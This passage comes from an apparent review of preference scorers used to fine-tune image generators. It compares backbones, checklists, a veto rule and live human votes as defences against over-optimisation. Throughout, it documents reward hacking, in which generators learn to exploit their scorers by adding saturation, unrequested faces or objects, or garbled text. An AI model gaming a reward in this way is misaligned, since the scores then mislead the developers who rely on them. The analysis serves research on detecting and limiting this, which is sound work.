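| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Prompt matching | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case. With HPSv2, it ended well above the original generator's 0.547, and aesthetics stayed slightly above its starting value. The aesthetic ratings fell most in the two runs that included HPSv2, probably because the images became less saturated.

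These gains are large, but GPT-4o judged realism and another VLM supplied the reward, so both may miss the same artifacts. ArtifactReward also ranks about one pair in five incorrectly, and longer training could produce images that it scores too highly. Human ratings of images from several points in training would be a better test.

Ban and colleagues went further and broke quality down into checklists. A VLM wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether a logo is round, and another VLM answered them during training. Training on this faithfulness checklist alone gave a win rate of only 36.6%, because the images lost detail and style. Combining it with a preference score worked much better, but the checklist encouraged a new way of gaming the score, in which the generator sometimes added objects that made the requested content easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys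 that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

To stop this, the researchers added a second checklist that penalises things the prompt doesn't call for. They applied it only to prompts that a VLM classified as strict, because someone who asks for "cat in red moccasins" probably welcomes some invention. Applying it to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena scorer and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore.

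They then examined 205 cases in which this version had failed and found two recurring tricks: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photographic images for prompts that specified another style. They built a detector for each. The obvious next step is to add the detectors' verdicts to the reward, but then the generator can earn points just by satisfying the detectors. The researchers used them as a veto instead. Let $z$ be the preference score after rescaling, so that the average image in the batch has 0. The rule replaces it with

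$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0), \qquad v = \max_h\, g_h\, r_h,$$

where $r_h$ is 1 if detector $h$ finds its fault and $g_h$ is 1 if that fault matters for the prompt. An image with garbled text and a preference score of 1.8 gets 0. If its score was −0.5, it keeps −0.5. An image without the fault keeps its score and earns no bonus.

The table shows percentage win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. Every row includes a preference score and the faithfulness checklist, and all but the first also include the second checklist for strict prompts.

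| Reward | Arena scorer, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena scorer, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With second checklist | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With detectors added to the reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| With detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

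The veto clearly beats adding the detectors to the reward, though the researchers tried only one weight for the added term, and a smaller one might have done less damage. The veto doesn't beat leaving the detectors out. Three of the four comparisons are slightly worse with it and one is slightly better, all within or near the margin of error of about 2.5 points. With the veto, the generator won more often on faithfulness and clean text and less often on composition, which may be why averaging the weights of the two generators works best. All of these results come from a single training run per setting.

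The rule gives a vetoed image the same preference score as an average one, so it removes the reward for a trick but doesn't penalise it. It also covers only tricks that someone has already written a detector for.

The checklists helped even with PickScore, a small scorer from 2023, so a good deal of the protection came from parts of the reward other than the scorer. More preference data helped further. When the researchers used both checklists with an Arena scorer trained on 10,000 votes, the generator won 53.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini. It won 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. With the scorer trained on all the votes but no checklists, it won only 50.7%.

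### Blaming the optimiser

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training method. During generation, early steps determine the broad structure of an image and late steps determine texture and colour. Gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT train only the late steps, because gradients through many steps are unstable and take a lot of computation. The researchers argue that this makes the generator especially likely to exploit a scorer's biases about colour and fine detail.

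Their alternative, Direct-Align, starts from a finished image $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ that it has chosen itself:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

Because the noise is known, the method can remove most of it exactly and leave only a small part for the generator to predict. The result is clear enough to score even at an early step, when the image is almost all noise, so training can include those steps too.

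The full method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, with words such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt the first time and "CG render" the second, and rewards the difference. For a CLIP-type scorer, that is

$$r = s(p_1, y) - s(p_2, y) \;\propto\; E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot\big(E_{\text{txt}}(p_1) - E_{\text{txt}}(p_2)\big).$$

If a reddish tint adds 2 points under both prompts, it cancels out. TextNorm uses a similar comparison between prompts.

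The table compares both methods with the original FLUX.1-dev. The middle columns show the percentage of images that human raters called excellent. GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present and have the right properties.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.678 | – |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.668 | 16 |
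| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.665 | 5.3 |

SRPO got impressive human ratings by training on a CLIP-type scorer that other methods had exploited, but its optimiser, Direct-Align, wasn't enough on its own. Direct-Align alone raised the HPSv2.1 score but got slightly lower human ratings than the original, much like the older methods. Human ratings improved only once the reward had changed too.

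The new reward also no longer measures overall preference. The subtraction removes much of what HPSv2.1 learned about which images people like, along with its biases, and leaves mainly the difference between a realistic photo and a computer rendering. Raters apparently found FLUX.1-dev's images not realistic enough, so rewarding realism was a good choice. The improvement didn't show up in HPSv2.1's average score, which was the same after SRPO as before. A developer who wanted better composition or more accurate hands would need a pair of phrases that the scorer's text encoder associates with those qualities, and such a pair may not exist.

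SRPO's run was also short. It took about ten minutes on 32 GPUs, a third of the computing time that Direct-Align used. Stopping early can't explain a rise from 5.3% to 29.4%, but it may be part of the reason no new trick appeared.

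## Comparisons between architectures

Most comparisons are between preference scorers that differ in backbone, training data and the instructions given to raters. For example, Ma and colleagues had several scorers choose the best of four generators for a prompt, then the best image in each of several rounds of refinement. When people compared 100 of the results, they preferred HPSv3's choices to ImageReward's 87% of the time. But the two scorers differ in backbone, size, resolution, loss and data, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

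A few experiments change only one or two of these things, so they test more fairly whether a design makes scorers more robust, in either sense.

### Swapping the backbone

Ma and colleagues retrained their scorer on the same data with two smaller backbones. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

| Backbone | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv2 test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
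| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The 2-billion-parameter VLM beats CLIP by 2.8 points on HPDv3 but does worse on the other three test sets, so using a VLM is not enough to beat CLIP consistently. Increasing the VLM's size from 2 to 7 billion parameters adds 4.6 to 10.6 points. Most of HPSv3's advantage over CLIP in this experiment therefore seems to come from the size of the VLM.

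The retrained CLIP is a weak baseline, though. It scored only 63.5% on HPDv3 after training on it, while PickScore and HPSv2, which use the same kind of backbone, scored 65.6% and 65.3% without training on it. It also trails PickScore by 6.6 points on Pick-a-Pic, although its training data included Pick-a-Pic pairs. Training settings that work for a large VLM may not suit CLIP, in which case the difference in architecture explains only part of the 13.4-point gap on HPDv3.

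The small VLM may have had the same problem. It scored about the same on HPDv3 as the 7-billion-parameter version trained only on HPDv2, which scored 66.6%. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on the full data mixture added 10.3 points, almost exactly as much as increasing the model's size from 2 to 7 billion parameters. Perhaps a scorer needs both the data and a backbone large enough to learn from it.

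Ma and colleagues also compared their uncertainty-aware loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the 7-billion-parameter backbone. The new loss added 0.7 points on ImageReward's test set, 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic, 0.1 on HPDv2 and 0.6 on HPDv3. The larger gain on Pick-a-Pic makes sense because its labels are so noisy, but HPSv3 scored much lower on that test set in the re-test. If the two measurements differ because of how they treat ties, the 2.2-point gain could still be roughly right. The other gains are small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

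### Image generators as backbones

DiT-Reward is built on an image generator and HPSv3 on a VLM. They are a good pair for comparing the two approaches because they learned from the same data mixture and have backbones of similar size (8.1 and about 7 billion parameters). Their standard losses differ, but one version of HPSv3 uses the same ordinary Bradley–Terry loss as DiT-Reward, so it is the fairest comparison. DiT-Reward leads that version by 0.9 points on ImageReward's test set, 0.3 on HPDv2 and 1.3 on HPDv3. A generator can evidently be about as good a starting point as a VLM, but these leads don't establish that it is a better one.

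Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the generator and how much of it they trained.

| Backbone | Part trained | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv2 test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion) | Whole network | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion) | Added head only | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
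| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion) | Whole network | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

The scorer in the middle row uses a frozen generator with a trained head of about 10 million parameters. It reaches 72.3% on HPDv3, higher than any CLIP-type scorer, but on the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic test sets it does no better than the original CLIP without preference training (57.1% and 60.8%).

One possible explanation, also raised for HPSv3++, is that the head has learned to recognise generators. A network that has learned to produce images in fine detail may easily pick up traces that another generator leaves in its images. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation. It can't account for everything DiT-Reward has learned, because training the whole network improves results on all four test sets.

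An experiment with the latent scorer DiNa-LRM provides similar evidence. Liu and colleagues trained versions of it on HPDv3 pairs, varying only how much noise was added to the latents and how the loss accounted for that noise.

| Noise during training | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | ImageReward | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Fixed level of 0.7 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 59.9 | 68.0 |
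| Random level | 75.1 | 78.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Random level, with more uncertainty at higher noise | 75.0 | 82.1 | 60.3 | 68.4 |

Training with noise adds nearly 23 points on HPDv2 but makes no apparent difference on HPDv3. Noise hides fine texture, so a scorer trained with it can't rely on small traces peculiar to the generators in its training data. This improves accuracy on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but the gain is only 1 or 2 points on the two sets other than HPDv2, so HPDv2 must be unusually sensitive to this choice. Liu and colleagues also normally test with a noise level of 0.4, which could have put the version trained without noise at a disadvantage.

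The layer that produces the final score mattered much less. Replacing DiNa-LRM's learned queries with plain averaging over positions lowered its average accuracy from 71.5% to 71.0%. This doesn't show that averaging is harmless, though, because small faults such as a mangled hand may decide the preference in only a few test pairs.

Results conflict on whether larger models make more accurate scorers. In the table from Yang and colleagues, the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 5.8 to 9.1 points more accurate than the smaller one when the whole network is trained. Liu and colleagues found no such benefit when they built DiNa-LRM on different generators. Its average accuracy was 71.6% with SDXL and 71.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but 70.2% with the 7-billion-parameter Z-Image-Turbo and 69.9% with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev.

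Neither comparison isolates size. Liu and colleagues used only the first 16 layers of Z-Image-Turbo and the first 19 of FLUX.1-dev, and they did not tune the settings for these larger networks. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 20 layers instead of 8 raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 72.8%. With the same Medium backbone, DiNa-LRM scores 75.0% on HPDv3 and DiT-Reward scores 71.5%. Part of DiT-Reward's apparent benefit from size may therefore come from a recipe that suits the larger backbone better, although DiNa-LRM also had the advantage of training only on HPDv3.

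### Fine-tuning a generator on each scorer

Yang and colleagues tested whether the two scorers remain reliable under optimisation by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on DiT-Reward and, separately, on HPSv3. Both runs used the same RL method (Flow-GRPO), prompts, batch size and penalty for moving away from the original generator. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average overall rating across the 18 checkpoints up to step 1,080.

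| Training | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

The generator trained on DiT-Reward came out ahead at every checkpoint with both judges. These 18 wins are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be, because all the checkpoints come from one run per scorer, and a run that starts well may stay ahead. GPT-5 rated the generator trained on HPSv3 below the original on average, but the averages include late checkpoints, and a developer would stop earlier and keep the best one.

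DiT-Reward's advantage came from visual quality, realism and detail, where it led by 0.38 to 0.49 points with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.62 to 0.69 with Gemini. It was about 0.1 points behind on prompt following, mainly because it fell back late in training. The weaker prompt following is consistent with DiT-Reward's design, because its final step leaves out the vectors for the prompt's words.

Even so, DiT-Reward did not prevent over-optimisation. Its own score rose from −0.94 to 5.06, a gap that implies people would choose the new images more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 rated the new images only 0.12 points higher on average than the original generator's, and DiT-Reward's score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Yang and colleagues inspected the images and found that reward hacking became visible at a similar stage in both runs, with step 1,020 marked as a common threshold.

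Under both HPSv3 and DiT-Reward, faces and objects became stiff and turned to face the viewer, and invented details piled up. HPSv3 also increased saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but led to muted colours, unrequested faces, and images that followed the prompt less well. Changing the backbone seems to have affected which flaws in the scorer the generator exploited more than when it began exploiting them.

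DiNa-LRM, which also starts from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and was trained on HPDv3, has a related fault. After 780 steps of a faster version of Flow-GRPO, the generator sometimes added people when the prompt didn't mention any, and it drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. Liu and colleagues found that penalties for moving too far from the original generator delayed such problems. The unrequested people and faces may come from something the two backbones share. A preference in the data could also contribute, since HPSv3 was trained on similar data and favours attractive faces.

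Several things besides the type of backbone differ between the DiT-Reward and HPSv3 runs. DiT-Reward starts from the generator being fine-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using any image generator from the benefit of using the same one. DiT-Reward also scores latents while HPSv3 scores finished images, and the two scorers were trained with different losses. Both judges are VLMs, like HPSv3's backbone, which could have biased them towards HPSv3, but they preferred the results of training with DiT-Reward. Human ratings of a few matched checkpoints, from several runs with each scorer, would make the comparison much stronger.

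Liu and colleagues also compared DiNa-LRM with HPSv3 by using each to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps with ReFL, a gradient method. PickScore, which they kept out of the training, rose faster with DiNa-LRM. But PickScore also rose in the experiments by Shen and colleagues in which human raters saw no improvement, so it is a poor check. Faster progress over 150 steps isn't evidence that a scorer will keep matching human judgement for longer.

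### Larger scorers and better results

Wu, Gao and colleagues ran the largest experiment on scorer size. They trained their generative scorer, RewardDance, from InternVL VLMs of five sizes. They used each scorer to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev and Seedream-3.0, a generator from their own company, ByteDance. They also used each scorer to select promising images while Seedream was still generating them, without changing the generator. Human raters then checked whether images for 240 prompts showed the main things requested, which gave a score out of 100.

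In the table, "familiar" accuracy comes from 2,500 held-out pairs from the scorers' own data, and "unfamiliar" accuracy from over 4,000 pairs in public collections.

| Scorer size | Familiar accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar accuracy (%) | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream, fine-tuned | Seedream, selection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
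| 2 billion | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Larger scorers helped Seedream substantially and consistently, and human raters confirmed the benefit. Almost any scorer helped FLUX.1-dev, but going from 2 to 26 billion parameters added only 1.2 points. With 240 prompts, the margin of error would be 5 or 6 points if each image were scored as pass or fail. Using the same prompts each time reduces that margin, but the order of the larger scorers on FLUX.1-dev could still be due to chance.

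Wu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger generators need larger scorers. As evidence, they report that moving up to the 26-billion-parameter scorer gained the full version of Seedream 3.2 points, but gained a version about a fifth of its size only 1.8. Another possible reason for the difference between Seedream and FLUX.1-dev is that ByteDance's preference data contains more images like Seedream's. Larger VLMs can also have better image encoders, so parameter count may not be the only difference between scorer sizes.

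The same table allows a rough test of whether a scorer's accuracy predicts the result of training. Wu, Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the better guide, because accuracy on familiar data drops between 2 and 4 billion parameters while Seedream's results keep improving. But on FLUX.1-dev, the five scorers rank in the same order by training result as by accuracy on familiar data, including the small drop at 4 billion. Accuracy on unfamiliar data also barely changes between 4 and 8 billion parameters, although Seedream gains 2.1 points there. With only five scorers, and with size affecting both kinds of accuracy as well as the training results, the data can't show which kind of accuracy matters more.

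Accuracy is even less informative for comparing scorers with different architectures. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 are within a point of each other on three of four test sets, yet fine-tuning on them led to different ratings and faults. So a large gain in accuracy within one family probably predicts better training results, but a small difference between two families is weak evidence of which scorer is better for training.

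### Does a wide spread of scores mean less reward hacking?

Wu, Gao and colleagues go further and claim to have resolved reward hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the scores during training, calculated over windows of 1,000 steps. The variance shrinks early with small scorers but stays high to the end with the 26-billion-parameter scorer. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform images that score well, and high variance as a sign that it is still exploring.

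High variance in the scores shows that the scorer still rates some images above others, and training depends on those differences. Once every image gets top marks, the scores can no longer guide training. A larger scorer may well take longer to reach that point.

The variance of a scorer's outputs doesn't measure whether the images are good or even diverse. A generative scorer's output is a probability, so if its average is $m$, its variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$. That limit is 0.21 at an average of 0.7, and about 0.02 at 0.98. The variance must therefore shrink as the average approaches 1, whether the generator has learned to exploit the scorer or to make excellent images.

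The variance also mixes two kinds of difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big).$$

The first term is the variation among images for the same prompt $x$, and the second is the variation between prompts. Suppose a generator always makes the same image for a given prompt, and half the prompts score 0.9 while the other half score 0.3. The variance is 0.09, although the generator has collapsed completely. The variance would also be 0.09 if the generator used a trick that raised the score from 0.3 to 0.9 in half of its images.

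Wu, Gao and colleagues use the same indicator to argue that a generative scorer resists hacking better than a regression scorer of equal size. A further problem with this comparison is that the two scorers' outputs are on different scales, so their variances aren't comparable.

The human ratings are better evidence than the variance. They show that training on larger scorers made images follow prompts better, so these scorers can't have been wholly exploited. However, the raters only checked for the requested content and might not have marked an image down for garish colours or an unnatural face. To support the claim, people would need to rate overall quality at several points in training, to see whether quality keeps rising with the score. Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since fine-tuning on Arena's 27-billion-parameter scorer also led to over-optimisation.

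### Numbers, words and side-by-side comparisons

Wu, Gao and colleagues tested the form of the output more directly, using 8-billion-parameter scorers and the same human check of prompt following.

| Scorer | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Regression head, one image at a time | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image at a time | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", compared with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

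Most of the improvement comes from having a scorer at all. Replacing the regression head with a "yes" answer adds 0.8 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 on Seedream, and including a reference image adds another 1.4 and 0.6. These gains are consistent but small for a test with 240 prompts, so they give little support to the argument that a regression head is seriously mismatched with a VLM.

The choice of reference image mattered more. Seedream scored 83.6 when the references were the two best of 16 candidates and 80.6 when they were the two worst, as one would expect from a score that can't exceed 1. Training the scorer on written reasons added 2.0 points, but those reasons came from a larger VLM, so the gain reflects extra information as well as a different format.

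*GenArena* compares judging images separately (pointwise) and side by side (pairwise) more broadly. Most of its judges are VLMs without preference training. In pairwise judging, the VLM has to choose one image, and the researchers present each pair in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie. The last row shows a VLM fine-tuned to rate images. The figures are the percentage of human choices that each judge matched.

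| Judge | Image generation, separately | Image generation, side by side | Image editing, separately | Image editing, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7 | 61.9 | 53.4 | 75.0 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2 | 54.7 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| UnifiedReward (Qwen3-VL 8B) | 64.2 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

The three untrained judges do much better when they see two images side by side than when they rate each one separately. Each judge is compared with itself, so differences in size or training data cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain comes from how the test counts ties. When Qwen3-VL rated edited images separately on a scale of 0 to 10, it ranked 58.3% of pairs correctly and 18.2% wrongly, and gave both images the same score in the other 23.5%. Counting each tie as half correct would raise its accuracy to about 70% and remove nearly half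 of the 25-point gain.

Whether the judge can declare a tie also affects its accuracy. When Qwen3-VL had that option in side-by-side comparisons on another set of edited images, it declared a tie in almost 40% of cases where people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on the pairs with a clear winner was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose.

Trained scorers have less to gain from side-by-side judging than untrained judges do. UnifiedReward improved by 2.8 points on image generation but got 1.7 points worse on the editing test. Preference scorers such as HPSv2 give each image a finely graded score, so they almost never produce ties, the most obvious weakness of rating images separately. Side-by-side judging may still help them notice small differences, but the benefit is probably closer to RewardDance's gains of 0.6 and 1.4 points than to the results for untrained judges.

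*GenArena* also reports that rankings of image-editing models from side-by-side judging have a correlation of 0.86 with a public leaderboard of human votes, while rankings from separate ratings reach only 0.36. The comparison is not controlled, because Qwen3-VL judged the images side by side while the separate ratings came from GPT-4.1 and were mostly taken from other papers. The correlations are also based on only seven models. A rough 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from −0.54 to 0.88, which includes the higher one.

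Side-by-side judging was also more stable across five repeated runs. It raised Qwen3-VL's consistency on GenAI-Bench from 0.73 to 0.86, where 1 means the same verdict every time and 0 means chance agreement. Stability is useful for a leaderboard, but a stable judge can still be wrong, and *GenArena* doesn't test what happens when a generator is trained against either kind of judgement.

### Limiting sensitivity to small changes

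Research on image quality metrics offers a more direct approach to exploitation. These metrics predict how people would rate the technical quality of an image and usually ignore the prompt. An attacker can often raise the score of an image $x$ by adding a change $\delta$ too small to see:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; f(x+\delta)-f(x).$$

Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, tried to prevent this by adding an orthogonal layer, which leaves the distance between any two inputs unchanged. They put the layer near the end of the network, removed 10% of the weights and briefly retrained the metric.

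The change reduced the score increase from a simple one-step attack by about a third in the metrics Linearity and KonCept. It reduced the increase from a stronger eight-step attack by 19% in Linearity and 55% in KonCept. In TReS, which contains a transformer, the one-step attack worked slightly better after the change and the eight-step attack worked equally well. The change also lowered KonCept's correlation with human ratings from 0.915 to 0.884. Training KonCept on attacked images gave much stronger protection but lowered the correlation to 0.815.

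One orthogonal layer can't limit the whole network, because the other layers can still amplify a change. Limiting all of them would create another problem. Take a 1024×1024 image with colour values from 0 to 1. A barely visible change of 8/255 in every value has a total size of about

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3\times 1024^2}\approx 56.$$

A mangled hand that covers 1% of the image and changes the pixel values there by 0.3 amounts to a total change of about 53, nearly the same as the invisible noise. If a strict limit based on this distance stopped a scorer from reacting much to the noise, the scorer could hardly react to the hand either.

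Reward hacking in image generators also tends to involve visible changes, such as saturated colours or extra faces, and a limit on small changes gives little protection against these. Meleshin and colleagues tested quality metrics, not preference scorers, so their results don't show how much the method would help in RL fine-tuning. It might be more useful against methods that follow the scorer's gradient, because these can find small changes that a generator would seldom make by chance.

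Work on quality metrics suggests a better way to test such designs. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 25 defences against attacks made without knowledge of the defence and attacks that can use its gradients. Fine-tuning a generator resembles the second kind of attack, because the generator trains on the scorer with its defence already in place.

The table compares the evidence for each factor. "Exploitation" refers to what happens when a generator trains on the score.

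| Factor | Evidence for it | Confounds | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone | Ma and colleagues: 10.6 points on HPDv3 from 2 to 7 billion parameters. Wu, Gao and colleagues: 9.9 points in prompt following on Seedream and 2.9 on FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 26 billion | Training settings may suit larger models; image encoders may also improve; preference data may suit Seedream | Good for accuracy, moderate for prompt following after training, weak against exploitation |
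| Newer and broader preference data | Ma and colleagues: 10.3 points on HPDv3 for the same network | The added data and the test come from the same collection | Good for accuracy on similar images |
| VLM instead of CLIP | Ma and colleagues: 2.8 points on HPDv3 for the small VLM, but losses on three other test sets | Size, resolution and a weak CLIP baseline | Weak |
| Image generator instead of VLM | Yang and colleagues: slightly higher accuracy and better ratings at all 18 checkpoints | Loss; scorer and generator share a backbone; VLM judges; one run each | Moderate for image quality after training, none for delaying exploitation |
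| Noise during training | Liu and colleagues: 23 points on HPDv2 | Noise level used in testing; gains of only 1 or 2 points on other unfamiliar sets | Moderate for accuracy, untested against exploitation |
| Uncertainty in the loss | Ma and colleagues: 0.1 to 2.2 points | Largest gain is on the test set with disputed results | Weak |
| Probability of "yes" instead of a regression head | Wu, Gao and colleagues: 0.3 and 0.8 points in prompt following | Few prompts; score variance is not comparable between the two forms | Weak |
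| Side-by-side comparison | *GenArena*: 6.5 to 11.4 points on image generation for untrained judges, 2.8 for a trained one | Different instructions; treatment of ties | Good for untrained judges, weak for trained scorers |
| Layers that limit sensitivity | Meleshin and colleagues: smaller score increases under attack in two of three metrics | Quality metrics, not preference scorers; pruning and retraining at the same time | Weak |

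## Checks against new human votes

When a scorer selects images or steers a generator's training, the resulting images are an unusual sample, so votes on older images can't show whether the scorer still works. The most direct check is to collect new human votes on the images the scorer has selected or shaped.

Selection can greatly increase the share of approved images that are wrong. Suppose a system generates up to 16 images for a prompt, stops when the scorer approves one, and shows the user that image. For the half of prompts that are easy, the scorer approves 90% of images, and 5% of those approved are wrong. For the other half, which are hard, it approves 10% of images, and 60% of those approved are wrong. In a test on random images, 10.5% of the approved images are wrong. But with up to 16 tries, the system finds an approved image for 81% of the hard prompts, so about 30% of the images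 users see are wrong.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, measured a gap of this kind using FLUX to generate up to 16 images per prompt. A second VLM rated, from 0 to 1, how badly the released images missed the prompt. The average was 0.310 when they set the approval threshold using individual images, and 0.162 when they set it using the images the whole procedure released. The second threshold is presumably stricter and so also leaves more prompts without an image.

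Ordinary best-of-16 always returns an image, so it doesn't give hard prompts extra weight in this way. But the highest-scoring of 16 images is more likely than a random one to have a score inflated by error.

### Live votes on fine-tuned generators

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported live votes on the generators they had fine-tuned with a preference score and checklists. In blind comparisons, visitors to Arena's site judged the images against those of other generators. The table also gives the win rate that each rating gap implies and the win rates from the two VLM judges. The judges' figures are for the versions trained with the Arena scorer, which are probably the ones that went on the leaderboard.

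| Generator | Elo rating | Implied win rate against the original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, original | 1132.8 ± 14 | – | – | – |
| FLUX.2-dev, preference score and both checklists | 1190.3 | 58% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev, final version | 1202 ± 13 | 60% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Ideogram 4, original | 1204 ± 4 | – | – | – |
| Ideogram 4, fine-tuned | 1224 ± 13 | 53% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

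The final version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points. The usual Elo formula turns this into a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 0.60.$$

If the margins in the table are independent 95% intervals, the true gap is probably between 50 and 88 points, which is a clear improvement and equivalent to winning 57% to 62% of comparisons. The gain for Ideogram 4 is only just outside the margin of error. The final FLUX.2-dev also averages in weights from a run that used the veto on known tricks, but its 12-point lead over the simpler version is too small to show whether this helped.

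These votes are evidence for the whole training recipe: the preference score, two checklists, the veto, the averaging of weights and a carefully filtered set of training prompts. They don't show that the scorer would have improved the generator by itself. Training on the Arena scorer alone produced no clear improvement in the VLM judges' evaluations, and Ban and colleagues report no live votes for that version. Entering it on the leaderboard, along with a version trained only on the checklists, would show the scorer's contribution much more clearly.

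The live votes also provide a rare test of the VLM judges. For FLUX.2-dev, the voters' 60% lies between the two judges' figures, somewhat closer to GPT-5.4's. For Ideogram 4, the voters' 53% is close to Gemini's figure and well below GPT-5.4's. Neither judge was consistently closer to the voters, although some of the differences may be due to different prompts.

### People and automatic judges on the same selected images

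Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, asked people to check two images for each of 398 prompts, one from best-of-n and one from RL fine-tuning. For the first, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated 16 images, a VLM was asked whether each showed what the prompt described, and the image with the highest probability of a "yes" was chosen. The second was a single image from a version of the same model fine-tuned by RL, with an object detector supplying the reward.

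The labellers worked separately and didn't know which model had made an image. They marked statements such as "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza" as true or false, and an image counted as correct only if every statement was true. Whether an image is correct in this sense is a narrower question than which image someone prefers, and people agree on it much more often. Two labellers gave the same verdict on 98 of 100 images.

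| Judge | Best-of-16 correct | RL image correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first check | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| People, second check | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

In the first check, the automatic judges and the people rated the same images. The second check used a new random draw of images for the same prompts. People favoured RL in both checks. The detector's scores showed a gap nearly twice as large as the one in the human votes, and the VLM judge's scores showed no gap.

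People found 280 of the picked images correct and 302 of the RL images. The VLM judge recognised 95% of the correct images from each source, but it also passed 41 of the 118 wrong picks (34.7%), compared with 18 of the 96 wrong RL images (18.8%). Those 23 extra mistakes on the picked images cancelled the RL version's lead in the VLM judge's results.

The picker was also a VLM, with a language model from the same family as the judge's. It had ranked each picked image above 15 others, so the mistakes that remained were mostly ones this kind of model misses. Bhatnagar tried two other VLM judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, and both passed wrong picks in the same way. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make it independent of the picker.

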